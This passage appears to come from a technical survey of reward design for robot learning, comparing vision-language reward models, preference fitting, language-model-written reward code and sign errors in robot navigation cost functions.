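| Rank | Model | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | RoboReward 8B | 0.67 |
| 2 | GPT-5 mini | 0.69 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 0.81 |
| 4 | RoboReward 4B | 0.85 |
| 5 | Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.85 |
| 11 | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 |
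| 22 | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.61 |

The general models in this table date from 2025, and newer ones may rank differently. Averages also hide large differences between robots and scenes. GPT-5's error was 0.28 on one group of videos and 1.37 on another, so a good overall rank does not show that a model suits a particular robot.

The average error also does not show which behaviour a model overrates. Suppose three episodes deserve scores of 1, 1 and 5. One model gives 2, 2 and 5, and another gives 3, 1 and 5. Both have a mean absolute error of 0.67. The first model gives the two failures the same score, but the second scores the first failure 2 points higher, so an agent that has not yet found the successful behaviour gets more reward for repeating that failure than the other.

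*RoboReward* tested whether reward models with lower error produce better robot policies. In the three simulated tasks, the reward model's accuracy correlated strongly with the trained policy's success (r = 0.83). The reward models were versions of the same VLM at different stages of training, so they probably made similar kinds of mistake. The correlation may be weaker across unrelated models.

The researchers then trained a real robot arm on two tasks, starting from a policy that occasionally succeeded. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

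| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human judge | 75% | 90% |

The VLMs ranked in the same order as on the benchmark, although only two were tested. The gap between them was much larger here. An average error about a quarter of a point lower on the benchmark went with five times the success rate on the monkey task.

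### Progress from token probabilities

Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, obtained a progress score without training a reward model. Their method shows a VLM the video up to the current moment, together with a statement that the robot completes the task, and asks whether the statement is true. The score is the logarithm of the probability of the word "True":

rₜ = log P("True" | video up to step t, instruction)

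This score is never positive. A probability of 0.01 gives −4.6, 0.5 gives −0.69, and 1 gives 0. The logarithm also magnifies differences between small probabilities, so a rise from 0.001 to 0.01 adds 2.3 to the score, as much as a rise from 0.1 to 1. An agent rewarded with the change in this score could therefore receive as much for making a hopeless attempt slightly less hopeless as for finishing a task that was 10% likely to be complete.

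The main comparison was with Generative Value Learning (GVL), which gives a VLM the frames of a video in shuffled order and asks it to write a progress value for each. Chen and colleagues measured how consistently each method's scores rose over time in 497 successful robot episodes they had collected, where 1 means the scores always rise and 0 means they are unrelated to time. With the same 8-billion-parameter VLM, GVL scored 0.32 and TOPReward scored 0.94. The VLM evidently contained information about progress that was missing from the numbers it wrote for GVL.

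The result reversed with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a different collection of robot videos, where GVL scored 0.57 and TOPReward scored 0.43. Chen and colleagues think the chat format that Google's interface requires may partly explain this. When they added such a format to the prompts for open models, performance sometimes also fell substantially, so the method is sensitive to prompt details unrelated to the robot.

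Any score that always rises over time gets a perfect 1 on this measure, whatever the robot does. To check that TOPReward responds to the instruction, the researchers paired videos of successful episodes with instructions for other tasks. The average score fell from −1.68 to −5.04, equivalent to the probability of "True" falling from about 0.19 to 0.006. The score therefore separates right from wrong instructions well, but the typical probability is so low even with the right instruction that a VLAW-style threshold of 0.8 would reject most of these successes.

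For charts and for the comparison with GVL, Chen and colleagues rescaled the scores within each episode so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. Rescaling requires the whole episode, so a robot cannot use the rescaled scores while it is still acting. It also removes the difference between success and failure, because an episode whose score rises from −6 to −5 ends at 1, as does one whose score rises from −6 to −0.1. They therefore used unscaled probabilities to detect success. Given a randomly chosen successful episode and a randomly chosen failed one, the 8-billion-parameter model would rank the successful one higher 94% of the time.

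Chen and colleagues also used the scores to weight the training data for a real robot, rather than as a reward to maximise. The robot imitated 50 demonstrations for each of six tasks, and steps at which the score rose counted for more. Each step's weight was exp(0.2 × change in score), capped at 2, so a rise of 2 in the score gave a weight of 1.49 and a fall of 2 gave 0.67. The robot's total over the six tasks, counting partly completed attempts, was 40.7 out of 60, compared with 28.7 when every step counted equally. Because the weights are always positive and the robot only copies what people have demonstrated, errors in the score can do less harm than they would if the robot searched for high scores.

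### Progress learned from demonstrations

Robometer is a VLM that Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained on more than a million videos of robots and people. For a successful demonstration, the target is the fraction of the video that has elapsed, so a frame halfway through has a progress of 0.5. That rule does not work for failed attempts, and labelling them frame by frame is expensive. The researchers therefore also trained the model to pick the better of two videos, which requires only an ordering. The pairs came from three sources:

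- a success and a failure at the same task
- videos of two different tasks, of which only one matches the instruction
- a demonstration and a copy of it that runs partly backwards, as if the robot were undoing its work

Both videos in each pair had eight frames, so that the model could not use length as a sign of quality. A third training component taught the model to recognise when a task is complete.

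Compared with the best earlier reward models, Robometer's scores had a 14% better rank correlation on average and were 32% better at distinguishing successful attempts from poorer ones. In robot-learning tests, policies that used Robometer succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those that used the best alternative. The tests ranged from reinforcement learning on a real robot to filtering demonstrations for imitation.

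Elapsed time is an imperfect measure of progress. If a robot drops a bottle halfway through a demonstration and spends the next fifth of the video picking it up, the time-based target rises from 0.5 to 0.7, although the robot has only returned to where it was before the drop. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, argue against correcting this with reversed video, because it can show physically impossible events and may not resemble real mistakes. They collected 3,156 episodes of parcel and bottle handling, marked the frames in which something went wrong, and made the progress target fall during those frames.

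The same study identifies a problem with averaging predictions into a single progress score, as many models do. If a frame could belong to either of two stages, a model might put half the probability on a progress of 0.2 and half on 0.8. The average is 0.5, which matches neither stage. Robometer averages in this way over ten progress levels. Wang and colleagues instead propose choosing the likely value closest to the previous estimate, which keeps the score steady but still lets it fall after a real setback.

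### From accurate scores to trained policies

In *RoboStep*, Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested several of these progress models more stringently, using each as the reward for training policies from scratch on 75 simulated tasks with the same learning algorithm.

| Reward | Average success |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks' own hand-written rewards | 67.0% |
| RoboStep, with a VLM checking each step | 49.0% |
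| Success or failure at the end only | 8.8% |
| RoboReward | 8.1% |
| TOPReward | 4.5% |
| Robometer | 4.4% |

None of these three progress models did better than a plain reward for finishing the task. Their developers had reported gains, but under very different conditions. *RoboReward* improved a policy that could already do the task occasionally, and TOPReward weighted human demonstrations. A policy that starts from nothing spends most of its early training flailing, which hardly resembles the videos the developers used to measure accuracy. The *RoboStep* test also used simulated images, while the benchmark in *RoboReward* consists of real video.

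RoboStep asks a VLM a narrower question, whether the current step of a task is complete. A separate model first splits the task into steps and writes a reward function in code for each, using positions from the simulator. During training, the VLM judges the current step from images. If it answers "yes", the agent collects a bonus and the reward for the next step takes over. The comparison with the progress models is uneven because RoboStep's rewards use exact positions that those models never see. RoboStep's policies also receive the number of the current step as an input. In a separate test on a subset of the tasks, where rules checked the steps instead of a VLM, removing that input lowered average success from 68% to 47%. RoboStep's 49% therefore shows that VLM verdicts can work inside a well-structured reward, but not how much of the advantage comes from asking for verdicts instead of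 progress estimates.

Zhang and colleagues' survey of progress rewards distinguishes whether a score tracks progress faithfully from whether it is useful in training, and these experiments measure both. An accurate score may be too sparse, too noisy or too slow to compute for training, and a policy may still improve with an inaccurate one. Robometer's 0.86 on the time-order measure and its 4.4% in *RoboStep* fit that distinction. A high score on recorded videos is good evidence that a model can sort or filter such videos, but much weaker evidence that it can train a policy from scratch.

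### Comparing two images

Asking which of two images is better avoids the need for a scale. The reinforcement learning algorithm still requires a number for each state, however, so someone has to turn the choices into scores. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If images i and j have scores r(i) and r(j), the formula gives the probability that the judge prefers i:

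P(i preferred to j) = exp(r(i)) / (exp(r(i)) + exp(r(j)))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(i)) gives an equivalent form:

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(i) − r(j))))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. A preference model is a network that produces these scores. Training adjusts it to reduce the loss −log P for the choices the judge made. Suppose the network scores a half-open drawer at 1.2 and a closed one at 0.2. If the judge prefers the half-open drawer, the loss is 0.31. If the judge prefers the closed one, the loss is 1.31, and training strongly raises the closed drawer's score and lowers the half-open drawer's.

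Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, used a VLM as the judge. Their method starts with a random policy and a random preference model, and then repeats these steps:

1. The agent acts in the environment, and the program stores images of what happens. The current preference model supplies the rewards, and a standard algorithm improves the policy.
2. At intervals, the program draws random pairs of stored images and asks the VLM which one better achieves the goal.
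3. The preference model trains on all the choices collected so far.
4. The program recalculates the rewards of all stored experience with the new preference model, and the agent continues.

Each comparison takes two calls to the VLM. In the first, the VLM describes in free text how well each image meets the goal. In the second, it receives that description and labels the pair 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is better, or −1 if there is no clear difference. The program discards pairs labelled −1. Only the goal description changes between tasks. The VLM makes its comparisons between training rounds, so the small preference model can provide rewards quickly while the agent acts. Because the images come from the agent's recent behaviour, the comparisons cover the states it currently reaches.

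The seven test tasks included balancing a pole, opening a drawer, folding cloth and carrying a glass of water. Cloth and water are hard to describe in text or code but easy to compare in pictures. Policies trained on the preferences did better than those trained on CLIP similarity or on scores between 0 and 1 that a VLM assigned to single images. The method assumes that one image is enough to judge a state, so it could not distinguish a robot that is waiting from one that has broken down.

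Pairwise comparison can take many VLM calls. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) instead has a VLM rank several candidates at once. A ranking of five images implies ten pairwise choices, for which RL-VLM-F would need 20 calls. Separate comparisons can also contradict each other, which a single ranking cannot. If a VLM picks A over B, B over C and C over A, no set of scores can reproduce all three choices, so the fitted scores will be a compromise.

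Language models can supply preferences without images. In Motif, a 2023 method that Wang and colleagues mention, a language model compares text descriptions of situations in the dungeon game NetHack. Motif then fits a reward to the model's choices and adds it to the game's own reward, which makes it a semantic term in the sense of r + λf. Chatbot training has used the same idea since 2022, when researchers at Anthropic combined a language model's preferences between answers with people's preferences.

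In 2025 Martin Klissarov, who led the work on Motif, and colleagues compared several of these sources of reward. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* summarises their findings:

| Source of reward | Finding |
|---|---|
| Similarity between embeddings | Poor match with the true objective |
| Numbers that a language model writes directly | Too crude for complex environments |
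| Reward functions in code | Better match, but they need a useful symbolic description of the environment |
| Preference models trained on a language model's choices | Most effective, though still noisy and sometimes rewarding unwanted behaviour |

This ranking agrees with the results of *RL-VLM-F*. It does not cover newer methods such as TOPReward, which uses the model's probabilities instead of the numbers it writes and avoids some of the weaknesses in the second row.

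### The free offset and the arbitrary scale

Comparisons say nothing about how large a score should be. If a constant c is added to every score, the difference between any two stays the same:

(r(i) + c) − (r(j) + c) = r(i) − r(j)

The Bradley-Terry probabilities depend only on such differences, so every predicted choice and the total loss also stay the same. The following three sets of scores fit any collection of choices equally well:

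| | Drawer closed | Half open | Fully open | P(half open preferred to closed) | P(fully open preferred to half open) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Second fit | −5 | −4 | −3 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Third fit | 5 | 6 | 7 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The second fit gives the agent a negative reward at every step, even when the drawer is fully open, and the third gives it a positive reward at every step, even when the drawer is shut. This difference can change the best policy if the agent's behaviour affects how long the episode lasts. More data cannot settle which fit is right. The learned constant depends on incidental details such as the network's random starting values, so two training runs on identical choices can produce different constants.

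The same holds for comparisons between video clips, where the formula sums the scores of all the frames. If both clips have H frames, adding a constant c to every frame's score adds H × c to both totals, so it cancels. If the clips differ in length, the constant does not cancel, but the fitted offset would then reflect whether the judge happened to prefer long or short clips.

The scale of the scores is a separate problem. Multiplying all the scores by 5 changes the predicted choices, so the data have some influence on the scale, but that influence reflects how consistent the judge is. When one image has a lead of 1 over another, the predicted odds that the judge prefers it are about 2.7 to 1. If the VLM prefers the open drawer every time, widening the lead from 1 to 5 reduces the loss from 0.31 to 0.007, and any further widening reduces the loss slightly more. The size of the lead then depends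 mainly on how long the network trains and what limits its designer sets.

When the judge is that consistent, its choices determine only the order of the states, which is not enough to determine the order of the policies. Suppose one route passes through states with scores of 0 and 3, and another passes through two states with scores of 2. Without discounting, the second route has the higher total, 4 to 3. Squaring the scores keeps the states in the same order, but the first route now has the higher total, 9 to 8.

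A gap in preference scores is therefore not in the same units as a task reward. The door robot gets +1 for reaching the door, whereas a lead of 1 between two frames describes the odds that a VLM prefers one to the other. This matters less in RL-VLM-F, because the preference model supplies the whole reward, and multiplying that by a positive number does not change the best policy. Once a task reward is added, the weight λ has to convert between the two scales, and a λ that suits one fit may be wrong for the next. If the typical gap grows from 1 to 5 as the preference model retrains, the semantic term becomes five times as strong at the same λ.

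A sigmoid function can bound the scores by compressing any number into the range from 0 to 1. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* applies one and multiplies the result by 0.9, which keeps it below the goal reward of 1, before using it as a potential. The free offset still affects how far apart the bounded scores are. After the sigmoid, the first fit in the table becomes 0.50, 0.73 and 0.88, with clear steps between the three drawer positions. The third becomes 0.993, 0.998 and 0.999, which almost removes the difference between a closed drawer and an open one.

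## Reward functions written as code by a language model

A language model can also write a reward function as a short program before training starts. For the door robot, it might produce this invented example:

reward = 1.0 × [reached the door] − 0.01 × distance to the door + 0.05 × [standing still near a person]

Each bracket equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The third term serves the same purpose as a score for "a robot waiting politely". The language model wrote the terms and set their signs and weights. During training, ordinary code evaluates the formula at every step, without another call to the model. *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with the method of Kwon and colleagues, which requires many queries to a language model for its verdicts during training.

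*Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, treats systems that use a language model to write reward code as a separate family. The language model writes the reward function, but an optimiser still has to turn it into behaviour.

A reward function written as code can use only quantities that exist as variables. A simulator supplies exact positions, speeds and contacts, but a real building does not. For tests on a real robot arm, Yu and colleagues had to locate objects with a camera-based detector and copy their positions into a simulation for the planner to use.

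### Searching for a better formula

The best-known system of this kind is Eureka. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, built a search around GPT-4:

1. GPT-4 receives the source code of a simulated environment, without any existing reward function, and a short description of the task.
2. It writes 16 candidate reward functions independently. Some may crash, but in every environment tested at least one of the first 16 ran.
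3. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy with each working candidate.
4. A separate task metric, such as whether a cabinet door is open, scores the policies, and the program keeps the best candidate.
5. GPT-4 receives that candidate and a text summary of how the task metric and each term of the reward changed during training. It then writes 16 new versions.

Ma and colleagues ran the five-round search five times per environment, which allows up to 400 candidates. According to the prompt for step 5, if the summary shows that a term hardly changes during training, the algorithm cannot optimise it as written, and GPT-4 should rescale, rewrite or drop it. If one term is much larger than the others, GPT-4 must rescale it. When the researchers cut the summary to the task metric alone, without figures for individual terms, the average normalised score on nine tasks fell by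 28.6%.

Across 29 environments with ten types of robot, Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% appears to include some ties, because it corresponds to 24 environments, and Ma and colleagues describe Eureka as better than or level with the experts on all nine tasks in one collection and 15 of 20 in the other. Earlier developers had tuned the learning algorithm's settings for the expert rewards, which favoured the experts, but Eureka chose its rewards using the metric that decided the comparison.

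Eureka still relies on a person for the metric that defines good performance. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, call this a serious limitation. In their own system, a language model derives the metrics from a description of the task. They found that the average candidate reward fails and that finding a good one takes several runs.

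### Restricting what the model can write

Language to Rewards gives the model much less freedom. Yu and colleagues wrote a set of simple terms in advance, and GPT-4 fills in their weights and targets. A planner then maximises

R = −Σ wᵢ nᵢ(rᵢ)

Here rᵢ measures how far some quantity is from its target, nᵢ is a function with its minimum at 0, and the weight wᵢ cannot be negative. Suppose a four-legged robot's target body height is 0.30 m and its actual height is 0.25 m. If nᵢ is the absolute value and the weight is 2, this term contributes −0.10. No choice of weight can give the robot a higher reward for moving away from the target. GPT-4 can still set a bad target or weight, or leave out a necessary term.

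Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 write rewards in two stages. It first described the motion in words by completing a template, then converted the description into code that set the reward's weights and targets. Their system reliably handled 90% of 17 tasks with a four-legged robot and a robot hand, compared with 50% for a system that combined ready-made skills. When the researchers skipped the description stage, GPT-4 often left out a reward term. For the task of opening a drawer, it included a reward for the drawer being open but none for moving the hand towards the handle.

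The restriction reduces performance on some tasks. Ma and colleagues adapted Language to Rewards to their own environments and built its ready-made terms from the experts' rewards where possible. The adapted method matched Eureka on simple tasks such as balancing a pole but performed far worse on tasks for robot hands.

In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a compact description of the environment and let it write a reward function of any form. Before training, a program ran each function and returned any error messages to GPT-4, and this cut the error rate from 10% to nearly zero. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, the resulting policies did about as well as those trained with expert rewards, or better.

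Such a check cannot detect a program that runs without errors but rewards the wrong thing. In one test, the instruction was for a four-legged robot to lie down, but it didn't specify which way up. A user saw only a video of the trained robot and the learning curve, not the code. The user asked for the other orientation, and GPT-4 rewrote the reward accordingly.

### How first drafts fail

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined what goes wrong when a language model writes a reward in a single attempt. Their 13 environments were nine grid worlds, in which an agent has to cross rooms, avoid lava or use a key to open a door, and four simulated robots. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a new reward function for each training run, and all agents learned with PPO. Most conditions had ten runs, each with a different random seed.

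The table gives success rates for the 11 environments that have a success criterion. "Refined" rewards went through up to three rounds of correction.

| Environment | No added reward | One-shot | Refined | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
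| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| MultiRoom-N6 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| ObstructedMaze | 0.5% | 7.4% | 6.6% | 6.5% |
| Reacher (robot arm) | 65.0% | 77.0% | 73.7% | 75.4% |
| FetchReach (robot arm) | 6.5% | 7.5% | 12.8% | 8.0% |

In the grid worlds, one-shot rewards raised the average success rate wherever the agent succeeded less than 12% of the time without them, though sometimes by less than a percentage point. They lowered it in the three grid worlds where the agent already did better than that. A flawed reward can do little harm to an agent that almost never reaches the goal, but it may lead an agent that can learn from the task reward alone to learn something worse.

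Results also varied widely around the averages. In DoorKey-8×8, the 58.3% average had a standard deviation of 47.3 points, because some reward functions worked almost perfectly and others hardly at all. When Wang and colleagues trained agents on one of these functions with ten different seeds, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points, so success depended mostly on which reward function the model wrote.

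Wang and colleagues sorted the faults they found into three types:

- Reward flooding: payments at every step outweigh the reward for completing the task.
- Misunderstanding the environment: the code misreads what an action or variable means, or uses one that does not exist.
- Weak shaping: the added rewards are too small to guide the agent.

The first two were common and the third was rare. In the clearest case of flooding, a reward function for DoorKey-8×8 gave +0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and collected a high total reward, but it completed the task only about 5% of the time. Fifty steps forward add up to a reward of 1 before discounting, and the agent can take them without looking for the key.

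Whether a model misunderstood the environment depended heavily on the prompt. In these grid worlds, action 0 turns the agent left and action 2 moves it forward, but a model may interpret the numbers as compass directions. When Wang and colleagues gave the models a complete list of actions and variables, none of the accepted functions used an invalid action number or an undocumented variable.

### Correcting a reward after a trial run

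To refine a reward, Wang and colleagues first trained an agent on it for a short trial of 500 episodes in the grid worlds. Automatic rules then checked the results. An average reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20% triggered a warning about reward hacking. If both figures were below 0.1, the rules triggered a warning that the shaping might be too weak. The language model received its own code, the results and any warnings, and wrote a new version.

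In one DoorKey-8×8 run, the first reward function gave 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for every step spent holding the key, so holding the key for 25 steps earned as much as opening the door. The success rate in the trial was 29%. The language model then removed the reward for holding the key and added rewards for progress across the room, and the success rate rose to 67%. After another revision it was 78%, and an agent trained in full on the final version reached 99%.

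This feedback accounts for only part of the large gains in the table, because the refinement prompt also listed common mistakes, which the one-shot prompt did not. When Wang and colleagues removed the list and the specific warnings, leaving the model only its results, average success fell from 97.6% to 68.6% in DoorKey-8×8 and from 86.7% to 11.5% in KeyCorridor. Restoring only the list raised it to 87.6% and 70.7%. Much of the benefit therefore came from general advice that the first prompt could have included.

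In a stricter test, each one-shot prompt contained the full environment description and the same advice, and refinement started from the same first draft.

| Model | Environment | One-shot with advice | Refined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
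| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

Running six tests makes it more likely that one will show a difference by chance, so Wang and colleagues applied a standard correction that requires stronger evidence for each. After the correction, none of the six differences was statistically significant. Refinement may still help, because a real gain could easily go undetected in ten runs with such variable results. With Opus 5 in KeyCorridor, for instance, refinement helped in four runs and made no difference in the other six.

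A simple search did about as well as refinement with the same number of model calls and training episodes. Haiku wrote two candidate reward functions, the program kept the better one, and Haiku revised it twice without seeing any warnings. The search reached 98.4% in DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7% in KeyCorridor. Both figures are higher than Haiku's refined results in the table, but neither difference is statistically clear.

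The warnings could also do harm. Two of the simulated robots had to run or hop forward, a task with no defined point of success, so the program always recorded a success rate of 0. Their average reward was around 2,000, which triggered the reward-hacking warning every time, and the model responded by removing useful terms from the reward function. The hopping robot reached an average return of 525 with the refined reward, compared with 882 when it trained on the ordinary reward for the same total number of episodes. Replacing the warning rule with one that tracked the trend in returns stopped the false alarms but did not reliably improve results.

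### Reaching the goal in the wrong way

A reward can produce a high success rate and still miss part of what the user asked for. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), the task was for a simulated humanoid to walk up to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. With a Eureka reward, the humanoid threw the package to the target instead. The success metric measured only the package's final position.

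The Reward Design Agent splits the instruction into subtasks and gives each one a term in the reward. After each round of training, a vision-language model scores every subtask from videos of the resulting policies and generates an explanation of what went wrong. The system keeps the reward with the best average score and rewrites its code using the explanations.

Lee and colleagues compared this system with Eureka, using the same VLM and amount of computation for both. A different VLM, GPT-4.1, rated alignment, their term for how closely the behaviour followed the instruction. Both measures range from 0 to 1.

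| Tasks | System | Success | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tabletop tasks | Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 12 tabletop tasks | Reward Design Agent | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | Eureka | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | Reward Design Agent | 0.42 | 0.70 |

On the humanoid tasks, choosing by success rate alone would favour Eureka. The alignment figures should be treated with some caution, because VLMs both guided the Reward Design Agent and judged its results, and two VLMs may overlook the same faults. Ma and colleagues had found a similar gap with human judges. They showed 20 people videos of two running humanoids, one trained with the best Eureka reward and one with a reward revised in response to a person's comments. A large majority preferred the second, although it ran somewhat slower.

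The package task also shows how one reward term can dominate another. At one stage the humanoid leaned its torso against the box and pushed, with little contact from its hands. The code rewarded hand contact, but the reward for moving the box forward outweighed it. The system's next version of the reward function multiplied the forward reward by the lower of the two hands' contact values, so the humanoid received no forward reward unless both hands touched the box. The policies already succeeded at the task early in the search, when alignment was only 0.30, and alignment later rose to 0.68.

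### What a reader can see in the code

Xie and colleagues count readability as a main advantage of reward code over a neural network that outputs a score. Some mistakes, such as a wrong sign, are easy to spot by reading the code. Ma and colleagues give an example in which a robot hand has to turn an object to a target orientation. An early version adds the distance between the fingertips and the object to the reward, so the hand earns more by keeping its fingers away. A later version replaces the distance with exp(−10 × distance), which is largest when the fingers touch the object.

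The final formula in the same example is harder to judge:

reward = 0.5 × rotation + 0.3 × closeness − 0.2 × speed penalty

The speed penalty was apparently meant to discourage fast spinning, but above a rotation speed of 0.5 it shrinks as the object spins faster. It is 0 up to that speed and exp(−5 × (speed − 0.5)) above it, so the amount deducted after weighting is 0.19 at a speed of 0.51, 0.016 at 1.0 and 0.001 at 1.5. The formula may still train a good policy, because the other two terms carry more weight, but someone who checked only the signs and weights, which look sensible, would miss the mistake.

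A weight alone does not show how much a term will contribute to the return, which also depends on the size of the quantity the weight multiplies and how often the agent can collect the reward. The +0.02 for a step forward, for example, looks negligible in the code. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *MLREF* that weights chosen by a language model alone are inconsistent from one revision to the next. Their system combines the model's weights with a measure of how closely each term's value followed task performance during training. This requires a log of every term, which Eureka's summaries also use.

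Comparing the code with an expert's reward is also an unreliable test. Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the experts', and a few that correlated negatively led to much better performance. Terms that are each reasonable can still conflict. When Lee and colleagues had a humanoid catch a basketball and throw it into a hoop, the reward for catching consistently discouraged it from trying to throw.

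## Sign conventions in rewards, costs and planners

A reversed sign, like the one in Eureka's fingertip example, is harder to spot when the number comes from a model's answer, because a value such as 0.3 could mean good or bad behaviour depending on what the designer asked. The correct sign also depends on whether the optimiser maximises a return or minimises a cost.

| Quantity from the model | Good direction | Sign in a maximised return | Sign in a minimised cost |
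|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the wanted behaviour | High | + | − |
| Similarity to an unwanted outcome | Low | − | + |
| Distance from a recommended behaviour | Low | − | + |
| Risk of a collision | Low | − | + |
| Probability of success | High | + | − |
| Log probability of success | High (close to 0) | + | − |
| Rating of quality, 1 to 5 | High | + | − |
| Rating of danger, 1 to 5 | Low | − | + |
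| Number of rule violations | Low | − | + |
| Penalty stored as a negative number | High (close to 0) | + | − |

A log probability enters a reward with a plus sign, because −0.1 is better than −4. It can look like a penalty because it is never positive.

A variable's name doesn't reliably show whether higher values are better or worse. *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao, 2026), a survey of robots that move among people, calls the same quantity a "social score" in a figure caption and a "social cost" in the text. Many programmers would expect a high score to be good and a high cost to be bad.

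### Negations that cancel

Suppose one programmer writes a function that returns −0.5 whenever the door robot cuts in front of someone, and names the result "penalty". A second programmer assumes that penalties are positive numbers and writes:

reward = task reward − penalty

Cutting in front of someone now adds 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5 to the reward. Doing it twice gives the robot as much reward, before discounting, as reaching the door. Each programmer's code looks correct on its own, and the combined program runs without errors.

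Negating a quantity twice is harmless if the programmer intends both negations. If the reward is minus the distance to the door, for example, negating it again gives a cost equal to the distance, which a planner should minimise.

One way to check the signs in a chain of code is to count the steps that reverse the order of the values, such as a minus sign or 1 − x. If a high model output is good, a maximised reward needs an even number of reversals and a minimised cost needs an odd number. If a low output is good, these requirements are swapped.

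For example, a VLM estimates a collision risk of 0.3. One function converts this into a safety score of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and another negates the score to make a cost of −0.7. These two reversals are correct for a planner that minimises cost, because a motion with a risk of only 0.1 has a lower cost of −0.9 and the planner selects it. But if the planning library also negates its input, there are three reversals and the planner selects the riskier motion.

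### A planner with a social cost

Song, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *VLM-Social-Nav*, built a navigation system for a small wheeled robot that shares corridors and doorways with people. Its planner considers possible motions, each consisting of a forward speed v and a turning speed w, and chooses the one with the lowest cost:

C = α C_goal + β C_obst + γ C_social

The first term draws the robot towards its goal, the second keeps it away from obstacles and the third makes it follow social norms. The weights α, β and γ cannot be negative, so each term must already be low for good behaviour.

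The social term starts with an object detector that looks for people, gestures and doors. When it finds one, the system sends the camera image to GPT-4V, a VLM, together with the robot's current motion and some rules of etiquette, such as keeping right when passing someone. GPT-4V replies with a direction (left, straight or right) and a change of speed (slow down, speed up, constant or stop). Code converts the reply into a recommended forward speed v_h and turning speed w_h, and the social cost is the weighted distance from that recommendation:

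C_social = w_l |v − v_h| + w_a |w − w_h|

Here w_l and w_a are two more non-negative weights. The distance is 0 when the robot does what the VLM recommends and grows with any deviation, so it can be used as a cost without changing its sign. GPT-4V outputs a motion rather than a rating, so there is no rating scale to misread.

In Song and colleagues' published prompt, the robot is moving straight ahead at 0.28 metres per second towards a person. Suppose the reply says to move right and slow down, and the code turns this into a forward speed of 0.18 and a turning speed of −0.30, where negative means right. The costs below are invented, and all weights are 1.

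| | Give way | Carry straight on |
|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Turning speed | −0.25 | 0 |
| Goal cost | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Obstacle cost | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Social cost | 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07 | 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40 |
| Total | **0.67** | 0.90 |

The planner gives way. Without the social cost, the totals would be 0.60 and 0.50, and it would carry straight on.

Now suppose a developer replaces the distance with a politeness score from 0 to 1, where higher is better, but forgets to negate it.

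| | Give way | Carry straight on |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and obstacle costs | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Politeness score | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Total with the score added by mistake | 1.50 | **0.80** |
| Total with the score subtracted | **−0.30** | 0.20 |

With the mistake, the planner chooses the ruder motion, and it can do worse than a planner with no social term. Suppose a third motion, cutting across the person's path, has goal and obstacle costs of 0.60 and a politeness score of 0.1. A planner that ignored politeness would carry straight on, at a cost of 0.50. The faulty planner cuts across, because its total of 0.70 is the lowest of the three. A developer who notices the rudeness might double the weight on politeness, but this would increase the cost advantage of cutting across over carrying straight on from 0.10 to 0.30.

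The distance version has its own sign convention, with left positive and right negative. If the code turned "right" into +0.30, the planner would minimise the distance correctly but steer left. Two people approaching each other have room to pass if both keep right, but a robot that steered left would move into the path of a person keeping right.

Song and colleagues compared their system with the same planner without the social cost. They ran each method 21 times in each of four situations.

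| Situation | Collisions without social cost | Collisions with social cost |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting head-on | 29% | 14% |
| Meeting head-on, person signals stop | 19% | 0% |
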